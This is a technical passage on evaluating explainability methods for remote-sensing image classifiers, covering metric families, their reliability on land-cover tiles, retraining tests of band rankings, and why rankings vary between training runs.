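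Dropping cloudy images doesn't remove this clue, because the gaps fall on the same dates as the clouds. *From Surface Forecasting to Observability Forecasting* (2026) keeps all the images and adds a channel that marks cloudy pixels, so that the model can tell a dark surface from a hidden one. A user can also score this channel separately from the bands, which makes the clue easier to find. A high score for the cloud channel on 12 May would reveal the shortcut. If a model has no such channel, the user can train a simple classifier on the cloud masks alone. If that classifier identifies crops better than chance, part of any seasonal profile may come from the weather.

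## Measuring the quality of an explanation on overhead images

A date profile can match the crop calendar and still reflect the weather, so a plausible explanation needs further checks, such as deletion and insertion curves. Klotz and colleagues group the wider range of metrics into five families and test two from each.

| Family | What it measures | Metrics tested |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | whether high scores mark what the model relies on | Faithfulness Estimate (FE), IROF |
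| Robustness | how little the map changes under slight noise | local Lipschitz estimate (LLE), average sensitivity (AS) |
| Localization | how well the high scores fall on the labelled class | top-K intersection (TKI), relevance rank accuracy (RRA) |
| Complexity | how concentrated the scores are | sparseness (SP), complexity (CO) |
| Randomization | whether the map changes with the model's weights or the class | model parameter randomization test (MPRT), random logit (RL) |

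The inventors of these metrics mostly had photographs in mind, and several metrics stop working when one class covers most of a tile.

### Faithfulness and robustness

The Faithfulness Estimate removes sets $V$ of pixels and correlates the summed scores of each set with the drop in the output:

$$\text{FE}=\operatorname{corr}_V\Big(\sum_{(j,k)\in V}\phi(j,k),\ f_c(x)-f_c(x_{V\leftarrow\alpha})\Big)$$

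Suppose four sets have summed scores of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If removing them lowers the output by 0.40, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.05, the correlation is 0.98. On a tile that is all wheat, the drops might be 0.001, 0, 0.002 and 0.001. The correlation is then −0.32, but it reflects differences of only 0.001 or 0.002. If all four drops are equal, the correlation is undefined. Even a faithful map can have a negative or undefined correlation on such a tile.

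IROF, which removes whole segments, always gives a score, but the score favours classes that cover a small area. Removing the top-ranked segments quickly lowers the model's output for a village but barely lowers it for the surrounding farmland, so the same method can look faithful for one label and unfaithful for the other. Removing the least relevant segments first reduces this bias, as the earlier test of replacement values showed.

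The local Lipschitz estimate adds slight noise $\delta$ to the image several times and records the largest change in the map $\Phi$ relative to the size of the noise:

$$\text{LLE}=\max_{\delta}\frac{\lVert\Phi(x)-\Phi(x+\delta)\rVert}{\lVert\delta\rVert}$$

If three noisy copies each differ from the tile by 0.5, and their maps differ from the original map by 0.10, 0.15 and 0.40, the estimate is 0.40/0.5 = 0.8. Lower is better. Average sensitivity uses the mean change instead of the largest and divides it by the size of the image. Neither formula corrects for the scale of the map, so multiplying every score by 0.1 also multiplies both results by 0.1. Maps therefore need a common scale before comparison.

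These two metrics don't depend on how much of the tile a class covers, but they do depend on the noise used. Klotz and colleagues advise using noise that occurs in real images, which is roughly additive in multispectral data and multiplicative (speckle) in radar data. Unrealistic noise may make the model unreliable, which may change the map.

### Localization and complexity when a class fills the tile

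Localization metrics need a reference mask $S$ that shows where the class lies. Top-K intersection takes the set $I_K$ of the $K$ highest-scoring pixels and measures the share that falls inside the mask:

$$\text{TKI}=\frac{|I_K\cap S|}{K}$$

If farmland covers 80 per cent of a tile, a random map scores about 0.8 for farmland, and if it covers the whole tile, every map scores exactly 1. A simple correction for a class with area share $p$ is $(\text{TKI}-p)/(1-p)$, which is 0 for a random map and 1 for a perfect one. It is undefined when $p=1$, as it should be, since the mask then gives no information about where the evidence lies.

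Relevance rank accuracy takes as many of the highest-scoring pixels as the class has pixels and measures the share inside the mask, so chance again gives about $p$. The pointing game checks only the highest-scoring pixel. In *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark on photographs, a random point landed in the object's box 61 per cent of the time. Its main metric is therefore an energy-based version, which measures the share of the total score inside the exact mask and doesn't saturate on photographs. On a tile with a single class, this share is also always 1.

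A low localization score is also hard to interpret. Ships usually appear on water, and a classifier may label a tile "ship" partly because of the sea. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out that localization metrics penalise even a faithful explanation in such cases. Reference masks can also be out of date, which matters more for satellite images than for photographs because the ground may have changed since someone mapped it.

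Complexity metrics reward maps that concentrate their scores on few pixels. Sparseness is the Gini index, familiar from income statistics. With the $D$ scores sorted from lowest to highest as $a_1,\dots,a_D$, it is

$$\text{SP}=\frac{\sum_{i}(2i-D-1)\,a_i}{D\sum_i a_i}$$

A map with equal scores over a share $p$ of the tile and zero elsewhere has a sparseness of $1-p$. If a village covers 10 per cent of a tile and farmland covers the other 90 per cent, and the model uses all of each, the ideal maps for the two classes score 0.9 and 0.1, so the metric mostly measures the size of the class.

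Sparseness can give the wrong map a higher score. In the forest tile from the section on occlusion and LRP, the even occlusion map had a sparseness of 0.08 and the concentrated LRP map 0.47. The LRP map would score higher whether or not the network relied on that small area. The other complexity metric is the entropy of the scores, where lower is simpler. An even map of a 120 by 120 pixel tile has an entropy of 9.57, and one confined to a tenth of the tile has 7.27.

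### Randomization

A method that gives the same map for a trained network and for one with random weights can't be explaining what the network learned. Höhl and colleagues mention early tests of this kind in which most of the backpropagation methods failed. The version that Klotz and colleagues use compares the complexity $\xi$ of the two maps, measured as the entropy of a histogram of their scores:

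$$\text{MPRT}=\frac{\xi(\Phi(x,f_{\text{random}}))-\xi(\Phi(x,f))}{\xi(\Phi(x,f))}$$

If the map's entropy rises from 2.0 for the trained network to 2.5 for the random one, the result is (2.5 − 2.0) / 2.0 = 0.25. A method that ignores the weights gets 0. Class size has little effect because both maps show the same tile.

The random logit test compares the maps for two classes with a structural similarity index, and lower similarity is better. It is less suitable for multi-label scenes because classes such as "beach" and "sea" may both depend on the same water. If they do, similar maps are correct.

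### How reliable the ten metrics are

Nobody knows the true explanation of a trained network, so Klotz and colleagues tested whether the metrics behave consistently. They trained a ResNet-50 on BigEarthNet and separate ResNet-18s on DeepGlobe and Five Billion Pixels, then explained the predictions with occlusion, LIME, LRP, DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM. They made one map per label and summed the scores across bands, so the results don't cover band rankings.

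Their tool, MetaQuantus, adds noise to the image or to the network's weights and recomputes each metric. A disturbance is minor if the predicted label stays the same and disruptive if it changes. A reliable metric should meet four conditions:

- After a minor disturbance, its scores keep the same distribution (by a Wilcoxon signed-rank test).
- After a minor disturbance, it ranks the explanation methods in the same order.
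- After a disruptive disturbance, the distribution of its scores changes.
- After a disruptive disturbance, the undisturbed case scores higher than the disturbed one.

Each of the four conditions gives a value from 0 to 1, and the reliability score is the average of these values across both kinds of noise. Each test used 512 images.

A useless metric that always returned 1 would meet both conditions for minor disturbances and neither for disruptive ones, so its reliability would be 0.5. Top-K intersection and relevance rank accuracy were only slightly higher, at 0.51 and 0.52. Both had high scores for minor disturbances and low scores for disruptive ones, as expected if their output is constant on many tiles. This pattern was clearest on DeepGlobe, where tiles have only 1.7 labels on average.

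The local Lipschitz estimate was the most reliable metric at 0.79, and the other seven scored between 0.56 and 0.68. The faithfulness metrics did poorly on the last condition. On BigEarthNet, the undisturbed case outranked the disturbed one in 28 per cent of comparisons for the Faithfulness Estimate and in 1 per cent for IROF. This is probably partly because land cover is redundant, so removing pixels barely changes the output. Unrealistic replacement values may also contribute.

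### Five methods against random maps

The team also scored a random control, a map of numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, on 1,024 test images per dataset. The table gives reliability and the methods' scores, averaged over the three datasets and scaled so that higher is always better.

| Metric | Reliability | Grad-CAM | DeepLIFT | Occlusion | LRP | LIME | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
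| LLE | 0.79 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| AS | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| MPRT | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| CO | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| IROF | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| RL | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| SP | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| FE | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
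| RRA | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| TKI | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

Grad-CAM has the highest unweighted average of the ten scores (0.65), followed by DeepLIFT (0.58), occlusion (0.57), LRP (0.52), LIME (0.50) and the random map (0.46). Using only the best metric of each family, as Klotz and colleagues also do, slightly widens the gap between LIME (0.41) and the random map (0.35), but shrinks Grad-CAM's lead over DeepLIFT from 0.07 to 0.02.

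Grad-CAM's advantage in localization is mostly confined to DeepGlobe. On BigEarthNet it scored 0.50 for top-K intersection and 0.43 for relevance rank accuracy, compared with 0.47 and 0.42 for random maps, and its rank accuracy was the lowest of the five methods. After the correction above, with the random map's score as chance, Grad-CAM's top-K intersection is 0.06 on BigEarthNet, 0.05 on Five Billion Pixels and 0.37 on DeepGlobe. BigEarthNet's reference masks come from an existing land-cover product, so errors in the masks may explain part of the poor result there. They can't explain the equally poor result on Five Billion Pixels, because people drew its masks by hand, as they did for DeepGlobe.

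A random map should score about the class's share of the tile on both localization metrics, but on DeepGlobe it scored 0.59 on one and 0.37 on the other. Comparing each method with the random map on the same metric is therefore safer than comparing it with a theoretical chance level.

IROF distinguishes real maps from random ones but hardly distinguishes the methods, which all score between 0.58 and 0.61. DeepLIFT ranks first on one of the two robustness metrics and last on the other, so any claim that it is "robust" should specify the formula and the noise used.

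Grad-CAM's stability may come partly from its low resolution, because faint noise averages out within a large feature-map cell. Occlusion with 50-pixel windows is also coarse, and it too scores well on average sensitivity. A coarse map can be stable and still miss the evidence a user wants to find.

### Run times

Average times on DeepGlobe, in seconds, were:

| Explanation method | Time | Metric | Time |
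|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.12 | RL | 0.03 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.26 | SP, CO | 0.06 each |
| LRP | 0.38 | TKI, RRA | 0.10, 0.16 |
| Occlusion | 2.04 | FE | 3.39 |
| LIME | 28.63 | MPRT, LLE, AS | 11.10, 11.97, 12.15 |
| Random map | 0.04 | IROF | 13.26 |

At these speeds, explaining one label in each of 1,024 tiles takes about two minutes with Grad-CAM and eight hours with LIME. Computing all ten metrics takes 52 seconds per explanation, or about 15 hours for all 1,024. The three most reliable metrics are among the slowest because they recompute the explanation many times, so their running time also depends on the explanation method. LIME, for example, would take almost five minutes to explain ten noisy copies of a tile.

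### Reliable metrics can still be invalid

MetaQuantus tests how consistently a metric behaves, but it can't test whether the metric measures the quality of an explanation. A metric can be reliable and still be wrong. Klotz and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call their results indicative.

In the same study, the local Lipschitz estimate is the most reliable of the ten metrics, yet on DeepGlobe it scored random maps at 0.78, LIME at 0.56 and occlusion at 0.43, even though random maps contain no information about the land-cover model. Average sensitivity and the random logit test also ranked the random map above all five methods overall. The random map wins the random logit test by design, because two independent random maps never look alike.

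Some other useless maps would do well too:

| Useless map | Does well on | Does badly on |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh random numbers for every image and class | AS, RL | complexity, faithfulness |
| Field outlines from an edge filter, whatever the model | robustness | MPRT, RL |
| One bright pixel at the centre of every tile | robustness, complexity | MPRT, RL |

Each map fails at least one family of metrics, which is the main reason to use several. Averaging across families is less informative than reporting each score separately, because a map that has nothing to do with the model can still get a good average if it scores high on stability.

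Metrics within the same family can also disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review, cites work by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method that scored highest on one faithfulness metric often scored lowest on another. The review recommends reporting such disagreements.

### Other comparisons on overhead images

According to Höhl and colleagues, the earlier comparison of ten methods by Kakogeorgiou and Karantzalos used four measures: the largest change in a map under slight noise, the map's file size as a proxy for sparsity, computing time, and how fast accuracy fell when the most relevant inputs were removed first. No method was clearly the best. Occlusion, Grad-CAM and LIME were the most stable, but their maps were coarse.

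Both studies find that no method scores best on every measure, and that Grad-CAM is stable but coarse. Occlusion does well in the earlier study. In the later one, it does well on the average sensitivity measure but not on the local Lipschitz estimate. The studies reach different conclusions about LIME's stability, possibly because of its settings. The number of altered tiles, the superpixels and the distance weighting all affect how much LIME's results vary between runs.

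File size and sparseness can also give opposite results on land cover. An explanation map with even values across a forest should compress to a small file, which counts as simple, but its sparseness is close to zero, which counts as complex.

*Quantitative Analysis of Primary Attribution Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods for Remote Sensing* (Mohan and Peeples, 2023) compared occlusion, LIME, HiResCAM, GradientSHAP and plain gradients on three kinds of image. It used one metric from each of the five families plus completeness, which requires the scores to add up to the change in the output. Occlusion had the best average rank on UCMerced (aerial colour photographs), GradientSHAP on EuroSAT, and HiResCAM on the MSTAR radar images.

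This supports testing methods on the user's own data, but the individual rankings are fragile. Mohan and Peeples evaluated only 210, 100 and 40 images, with no random control. On UCMerced, all five methods had normalised faithfulness scores between 0.020 and 0.056, and none satisfied completeness. The datasets had no reference masks, so Mohan and Peeples made them by applying an automatic brightness threshold to each band. A method could therefore score well on localization by highlighting bright pixels, even if they did not belong to the labelled class.

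For segmentation, Hammoud, Gizzini and Ghandour (2026), in *A Quantitative Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI in Semantic Segmentation*, compared six CAM variants on aerial images of buildings. They masked the highlighted pixels and counted how many building pixels the model still found, then repeated the test keeping only the highlighted pixels. The table gives the results for highlights above a threshold of 0.4. On the intact images, the model found 93.6 per cent of building pixels and wrongly marked 1.4 per cent of other pixels as buildings.

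| Method | Loss of building pixels, highlights masked (higher is better) | Loss of building pixels, only highlights kept (lower is better) | Other pixels marked as buildings, only highlights kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-CAM | 44.5 points | 18.8 points | 45.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 18.5 | 44.6 | 59.2% |
| Grad-CAM | 7.9 | 38.8 | 72.9% |
| Eigen-CAM | 4.6 | 46.1 | 40.3% |

Score-CAM does best in both tests on building pixels, but the size of the highlighted area can differ between methods even at the same threshold. If Score-CAM highlights more of the image, masking its highlights will destroy more buildings, and keeping them will preserve more, even if it ranks pixels no better than the other methods. Comparing each map with a random mask of equal area would show whether the size of the highlighted area explains the result.

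The last column shows that when the researchers masked the background, the model marked 40 to 73 per cent of the non-building pixels as buildings. The masked images were probably out of distribution, so the results of the second test partly reflect how the model reacts to masked ground.

### What experts can judge

Agreement with experts is a measure of plausibility. Lee and Li (2026), in *Evaluating the Alignment Between GeoAI Explanations and Domain Knowledge*, scored this agreement for flood maps. They grouped the inputs into radar, visible light and near-infrared and estimated Shapley values for the groups at each pixel, replacing missing groups with their average values. Because the Shapley values are approximations, they compared only the ranking of the groups with the ranking expected from physics. Under cloud, radar should matter most because microwaves pass through it. Under thin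 cloud, near-infrared should help too.

Five network designs were each trained ten times. Their accuracy under cloud was similar, with a mean overlap (IoU) of 83.6 to 85.7 per cent between predicted and true water. Agreement with the radar rule ranged from 54.7 per cent for SegFormer to 90.9 per cent for SMAGNet, with a standard deviation of 24 points across the ten SegFormer copies. Three copies of a single design produced similar flood maps but relied on different inputs. An explanation of one trained network may therefore not hold for another copy of the same design, even if both are accurate.

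In some copies of the network, visible light contributed most under thick cloud, where it can't show water. Lee and Li suspect that these copies learned that thick cloud and floods occur together. Such a comparison is most useful when, as here, a faithful but implausible explanation reveals a likely shortcut.

Agreement scores also need to be compared with chance. For thin cloud, all five designs agreed with the expected groups in more than 95 per cent of cases, but two of the three groups counted as correct, and a random ranking would score 58 per cent on this metric. For the radar rule, where only one group counted as correct, chance is 33 per cent. Lee and Li also scored explanations only where water was correctly detected, so the results don't show what went wrong in false alarms.

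Few studies ask people directly about explanations. Höhl and colleagues found one, by Paudel and colleagues, in which five crop-modelling experts first scored the importance of the model's features themselves. The researchers compared these scores with SHAP scores. The experts then said how strongly they agreed with the explanations and why. They understood the explanations and learned something about the models, but the task was difficult and left room for misconceptions. Asking for the experts' scores first was a good design, since people who see a heatmap first can usually think of a reason for what it shows.

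Five people are too few to compare methods, and agreement doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. A better user study would test whether the explanation helps experts predict the model's errors on new tiles. An explanation that persuades them without improving their predictions could do harm.

### Benchmarks where the answer is known

Artificial data can supply the answer that real images lack. *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (2021) builds its data from additively separable functions, in which each input contributes through its own term:

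$$y=\sum_i C_i(x_i)$$

The true score of input $i$ is $C_i(x_i)$. The study trains a network on such data and compares heatmaps from several methods with these true scores. The inputs don't interact in this design, so it can't test how a method divides credit between two bands when a model uses their ratio, as in NDVI.

*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) uses a classification task that is closer to overhead imagery. Each artificial image contains circular and square frames, and the label depends on which shape covers more area. If circles cover 900 pixels and squares 700, every circle pixel counts for the class "circles" and every square pixel counts against it. The evidence is spread over repeated objects, as in land cover classification. Grad-CAM can show only the evidence for a class, because its final ReLU removes the evidence against it.

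*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places geometric shapes on busy drawings from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Some shapes are very small, which tests whether coarse heatmaps can find them. This resembles the problem of finding cars or small ships in a large tile.

These benchmarks can all penalize an explanation that is faithful to the model. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the features that determine the label from the features that drive the model's output. For example, a network could learn to tell circles from squares by their corners alone, and an explanation that highlights corners would then be faithful to the network but score poorly on the benchmark. High accuracy makes such a mismatch less likely but doesn't rule it out.

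A multispectral version would need known evidence in particular bands. One option is to raise the short-wave infrared values in one small area of half the tiles and train a network to separate altered from unaltered tiles, with no other difference between the two classes. A good method should then give that band a high score in that area and low scores elsewhere. This would test whether the method can find isolated evidence, but not how it handles redundant land cover.

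### In what order to run the checks

The checks that can rule out a method come first below, to avoid spending hours measuring the faithfulness of a map that doesn't depend on the model. Fifty explanations are enough for a first pass. With all ten metrics, they take about 45 minutes per method if the method is fast.

1. Before computing any map, write down the expected evidence and ask the experts for theirs. Choose the output and the replacement values.
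2. Explain a copy of the network with random weights, then explain a second, unrelated class. If the map hardly changes in either case, stop using the method.
3. Run the method twice on the same tile, then on copies with realistic noise. Include a random map for comparison. If two runs on the same tile disagree, increase the number of samples before going on.
4. Remove inputs from least to most relevant and in the reverse order, with at least two replacement values. Compare the results with random rankings, and with random masks of the same area for segmentation. Report small and large classes separately.
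5. Measure localization only for classes that leave much of the tile uncovered, and subtract the random map's score. A low result is a reason to check whether the model uses the surroundings.
6. Report complexity as a description of the map, next to the area of the class, and leave it out of any ranking of methods.
7. Compare the map with the experts' expectations last. If an explanation has passed steps 2 to 4 and still looks wrong, investigate the model before discarding the explanation.

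## Testing a band ranking by retraining

The checks in the previous section test only whether an explanation describes a trained network. People also use band rankings to decide which bands to download, store or build into the next satellite. "Short-wave infrared matters most for this crop map" can mean that experts find the ranking plausible, that the network relies on short-wave infrared, or that a network trained without it would do worse.

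One of these claims can be true when the other is false. In the earlier example of two identical bands, a faithful ranking puts the band the model uses at the top and the other band at the bottom, yet a new network trained only on the bottom-ranked band would do just as well.

Experts can also be wrong about which bands a task needs. *Optimal Use of Multi-spectral Satellite Data with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) compared ways of choosing bands for mapping vineyards. The experts' bands gave the worst maps, which scored more than 5 per cent below those made with the bands an automatic search found. The comparison favoured the search, because the study reports the search's ten best settings but ten random seeds for every other method. But using all the bands also beat the experts' choice, so the bands they left out carried useful information.

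### How the retraining test works

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced the retraining test as ROAR ("remove and retrain") in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They ranked the pixels of every training and test image, replaced the top-ranked share with the mean colour, and trained new networks from scratch on the altered images. A better ranking should cause a larger drop in the new networks' accuracy.

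Retraining lets the network learn that the replacement value carries no information. The original ResNet-50 classified only 0.5 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly after a random 90 per cent of their pixels were replaced. Networks retrained on such images reached 63.5 per cent, compared with 76.7 per cent for networks trained and tested on intact images. Most of the original network's drop in accuracy therefore came from the unfamiliar inputs, not from lost information. Plain gradients, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did no better than a random ranking in this retraining test.

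The team also built a dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative, and tested a ranking that put the 12 uninformative ones first. When they removed features in that order without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the worst possible ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 uninformative features were gone.

When the test is applied to pixels, the shape of the removed area can reveal the class, as Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) showed in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. For example, if the task is to say whether an object lies on the left or the right, a good ranking blanks out the object's side, and a retrained network can infer the class from the position of the blank. The paper's alternative, ROAD, hides the shape with a less conspicuous fill and doesn't retrain the network.

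Smoothing a heatmap can also improve its ROAR score, even though smoothing can't add information about the network. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* by Song, Cha and Seo (2023), smoothing improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Coarse maps such as Grad-CAM's may benefit in the same way.

Removing whole bands avoids both problems, because every tile loses the same ones. The user can also drop a band from the input, so no replacement value is needed. *Data-Centric Machine Learning for Earth Observation* did this in 2024, ranking the remaining bands again after each round of retraining. This matters when two bands are redundant, because the score of one should rise once the other is removed. For crop yield, the network kept its accuracy after losing more than 80 per cent of its bands, and with one of the rankings a single short-wave infrared band was enough. The study compared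 its rankings with each other but not with random choices, so almost any band might have worked as well.

### A band ranking that passes the usual checks

*Illusion of Explainability*, by Sumit Tahiliani and colleagues (November 2026), adds the random choices. It uses PASTIS, a French collection of Sentinel-2 time series with 2,433 tiles of 128 by 128 pixels, ten bands and 38 to 61 dates per tile. The network, a U-Net with attention over dates called U-TAE, had to tell apart seven crop classes that an earlier network had classified well.

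The team trained this network twice with the same code, settings and random seed. Some GPU operations are not deterministic, so the two runs ended with different weights, but their test mIoU was almost the same (0.9131 for Run A and 0.9137 for Run B).

Three methods scored the bands. Shapley sampling adds bands to an all-zero input in 30 different orders per tile. Occlusion sets one band to zero on all dates. GradientSHAP uses gradients and takes real time series as its baselines. For Run B, the top five bands were:

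| Method | Top five bands, most important first |
|---|---|
| GradientSHAP | B6, B4, B5, B11, B7 |
| Occlusion | B7, B11, B5, B8, B6 |
| Shapley sampling | B7, B11, B8, B4, B5 |

All of the selected bands lie in the red, red-edge, near-infrared or short-wave infrared regions, which earlier research links to vegetation. This is weak confirmation, because eight of the ten bands lie in those regions. Any five bands would include at least three of the eight, and five chosen at random would all come from the eight 22 per cent of the time. The three methods share B5, B7 and B11, and three random choices of five would share that many about 6 per cent of the time.

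The agreement is weaker for individual crops. The team correlated the methods' band rankings for each crop and averaged over the seven:

| Methods compared | Ten bands | Ten principal components |
|---|---|---|
| GradientSHAP and Shapley sampling | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| GradientSHAP and occlusion | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| Shapley sampling and occlusion | 0.78 | 0.79 |

GradientSHAP and each of the other methods ranked the same band first for one crop in seven, which is about chance level. Shapley sampling and occlusion probably agree partly because both fill removed bands with zeros and track the same class probability.

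Tahiliani and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to correlation between bands, because the disagreement shrank when they trained a network on uncorrelated principal components. It may also have shrunk because components are easier to rank. The first three hold 98.4 per cent of the variance, so any method is likely to put them near the top.

Next came deletion and insertion curves for Run B, with three replacement values. The table gives the areas, and lower is better for deletion.

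| Ranking | Deletion: zero | Deletion: band mean | Deletion: another tile | Insertion: zero | Insertion: band mean | Insertion: another tile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley sampling | 0.074 | 0.225 | 0.250 | 0.641 | 0.472 | 0.386 |
| Occlusion | 0.079 | 0.226 | 0.242 | 0.556 | 0.458 | 0.411 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.260 | 0.299 | 0.286 | 0.176 | 0.330 | 0.324 |
| Random order | 0.245 | 0.343 | 0.324 | 0.246 | 0.352 | 0.326 |

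Shapley sampling beats random order in every test, but its lead on deletion falls from 0.171 when deleted bands are filled with zeros to 0.118 with the band mean and 0.074 with the same band from another tile. More than half of the original lead therefore depended on using the same fill to compute the scores and to run the test. GradientSHAP never beats random order on insertion. The Shapley and occlusion rankings from Run A pass the same tests, so they are plausible and faithful by the usual standards.

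### Retraining on the top and bottom five

The team then trained new networks from scratch on five bands at a time, mostly with five random seeds per set.

| Bands kept | Mean test mIoU | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0.911 | 0.002 |
| Run A's top five (B4, B7, B8, B11, B12) | 0.889 | 0.004 |
| Run A's bottom five (B2, B3, B5, B6, B8A) | 0.905 | 0.003 |
| A random five | 0.902 | 0.006 |
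| Run B's top five (B4, B5, B7, B8, B11) | 0.905 | 0.004 |
| Run B's bottom five (B2, B3, B6, B8A, B12) | 0.898 | 0.003 |
| B3 alone | 0.803 | 0.004 |

Every network trained on Run A's five highest-ranked bands scored below every network trained on its five lowest-ranked bands. With five seeds per group, this gives the smallest p-value possible in a permutation test, 0.008, or 0.048 after correction for six comparisons.

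The team also trained on 20 more random five-band sets. With the same seed, Run A's top five ranked last of all 23 sets, and the other sets' scores were close together. The standard deviation of scores was 0.0058 across sets and 0.0040 across seeds for one set, so about half of the variance between sets is training noise.

Run B's ranking gave the opposite result, with the top five ahead of the bottom five on every seed. The two runs' top fives differ in a single band, B5 instead of B12. That swap made a difference of 0.016, far more than either band's average effect across the random sets (0.003 for B5 and less than 0.001 for B12). How much a band adds depends on which other bands are present, and a ranking with one score per band can't show this.

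The result also depended on a third choice, whether to rank bands by signed or absolute scores. The main ranking averaged signed Shapley values over crops, so positive and negative scores could cancel. Ranking Run A's bands by their average absolute score swapped only B6 and B8 between the top and bottom five, and the top five then did better, at 0.901 against 0.895 (three seeds, p = 0.06). Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) warned in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* that inputs with negative scores often carry a lot of information about the task, and recommended ranking by magnitude when removing inputs.

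### Why rankings change between training runs

The full Shapley sampling rankings from Run A and Run B correlate at 0.92, but their top fives differ, with B5 in one and B12 in the other. For someone buying five bands, only the top five matters. Two more networks with different seeds behaved similarly, and only B4, B7 and B8 were in the top five of all four networks.

*A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) found the same gap in tabular data with 47 features. The linear model had the most stable full rankings, with an average correlation of 0.92 between seeds, while the tree models had the most stable top five features. Two copies of the neural network shared fewer than three of their top five features on average.

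Sampling noise in the explanation can also cause such changes. Whang and Stoyanovich (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, found that SHAP scores can differ substantially between reruns on one fixed model and input, and measured this noise separately from differences between trained models. In the crop study, differences between the trained networks were probably the main cause, because when Tahiliani and colleagues resampled the test tiles, B12 stayed reliably ahead of B5 in Run A and reliably behind it in Run B.

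Some instability is unavoidable. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when inputs are collinear, no ranking can be at once faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete (without ties). If two bands are interchangeable, equally good models can rank them in opposite orders. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then change between models, and a fixed ranking is wrong for some of them unless it ranks the two bands as tied.

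They recommend averaging SHAP scores over many trained models and reporting ties. If the scores of two bands differ by $\Delta$ on average, and that difference has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between models, the number of models needed is

$$M=2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

With a gap of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.03, this gives 25 models, and the average would still put the two bands in the wrong order about 5 per cent of the time. The average describes a family of models, so it doesn't show which bands a new model needs.

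### The participation ratio

Tahiliani and colleagues explain the similar results of different band sets by redundancy. They measure it with the participation ratio, a statistic that neuroscientists use to estimate how many independent signals a group of neurons carries. If $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the bands' correlation matrix, meaning the variances along its principal components, the ratio is

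$$\text{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_i\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

Two bands with a correlation of $\rho$ have the eigenvalues $1+\rho$ and $1-\rho$, so

$$\text{PR}=\frac{2^2}{(1+\rho)^2+(1-\rho)^2}=\frac{2}{1+\rho^2}$$

Two uncorrelated bands give a ratio of 2, and two identical bands give 1. A correlation of 0.5 gives 1.6, and the 0.98 assumed earlier for near-infrared and the red edge gives 1.02, barely more than one band. *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity* gives a form of the ratio that doesn't require eigenvalues, $k/(1+(k-1)r^2)$ for $k$ bands whose squared pairwise correlations average $r^2$.

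Five independent bands would have a ratio of 5. On cloud-free pixels, the 252 possible sets of five Sentinel-2 bands had ratios from 1.35 to 2.62. Most sets can therefore reconstruct most of the spectrum, which helps explain why so many did about equally well. With cloudy pixels included, the ratios ranged only from 1.08 to 1.45.

However, the ratio doesn't identify the best set. Run A's top five bands had a ratio of 2.39 and its bottom five 1.81, equivalent to typical correlations of 0.52 and 0.66. The top five also captured more of the spectrum's variance (99 per cent against 93) but did worse after retraining. Across the 23 retrained sets, none of the team's redundancy measures predicted accuracy.

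The participation ratio can understate how many bands a network needs because it ignores the labels. If two bands have a correlation of 0.98, their average accounts for 99 per cent of the variance and their difference for 1 per cent. If two crops differ only in that 1 per cent, a network needs both bands to tell them apart, even though the participation ratio is only 1.02.

Which bands work best also depends on the type of model. The team trained a simpler classifier, which uses one pixel's time series at a time, on all 252 sets. Run A's top five beat 92 per cent of the sets and its bottom five only 19 per cent, the reverse of the result with U-TAE, which also uses the surrounding pixels. A statement about which bands a task needs is therefore incomplete unless it names the kind of model.

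### How far the result reaches

The crop study used one network design, one satellite and fields in one country. Its seven crops are easy to tell apart, which makes bands easier to replace. With all 18 crop classes, every five-band set scored 0.026 to 0.032 mIoU below the full ten bands. The top five, taken from the 18-class network's own ranking, beat the bottom five by 0.005 and a random five by 0.006, but neither difference was significant with three seeds each. The study therefore shows only that following the ranking brought no reliable benefit, not that top-ranked bands are generally worse.

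The direction of the result was the same when the team rotated the test fold of the seven-class data. Run A's bottom five bands beat its top five on four of five folds and tied on the other, with an average gap of 0.009 (p = 0.057). With one, two or three bands, the top and bottom sets did not differ significantly.

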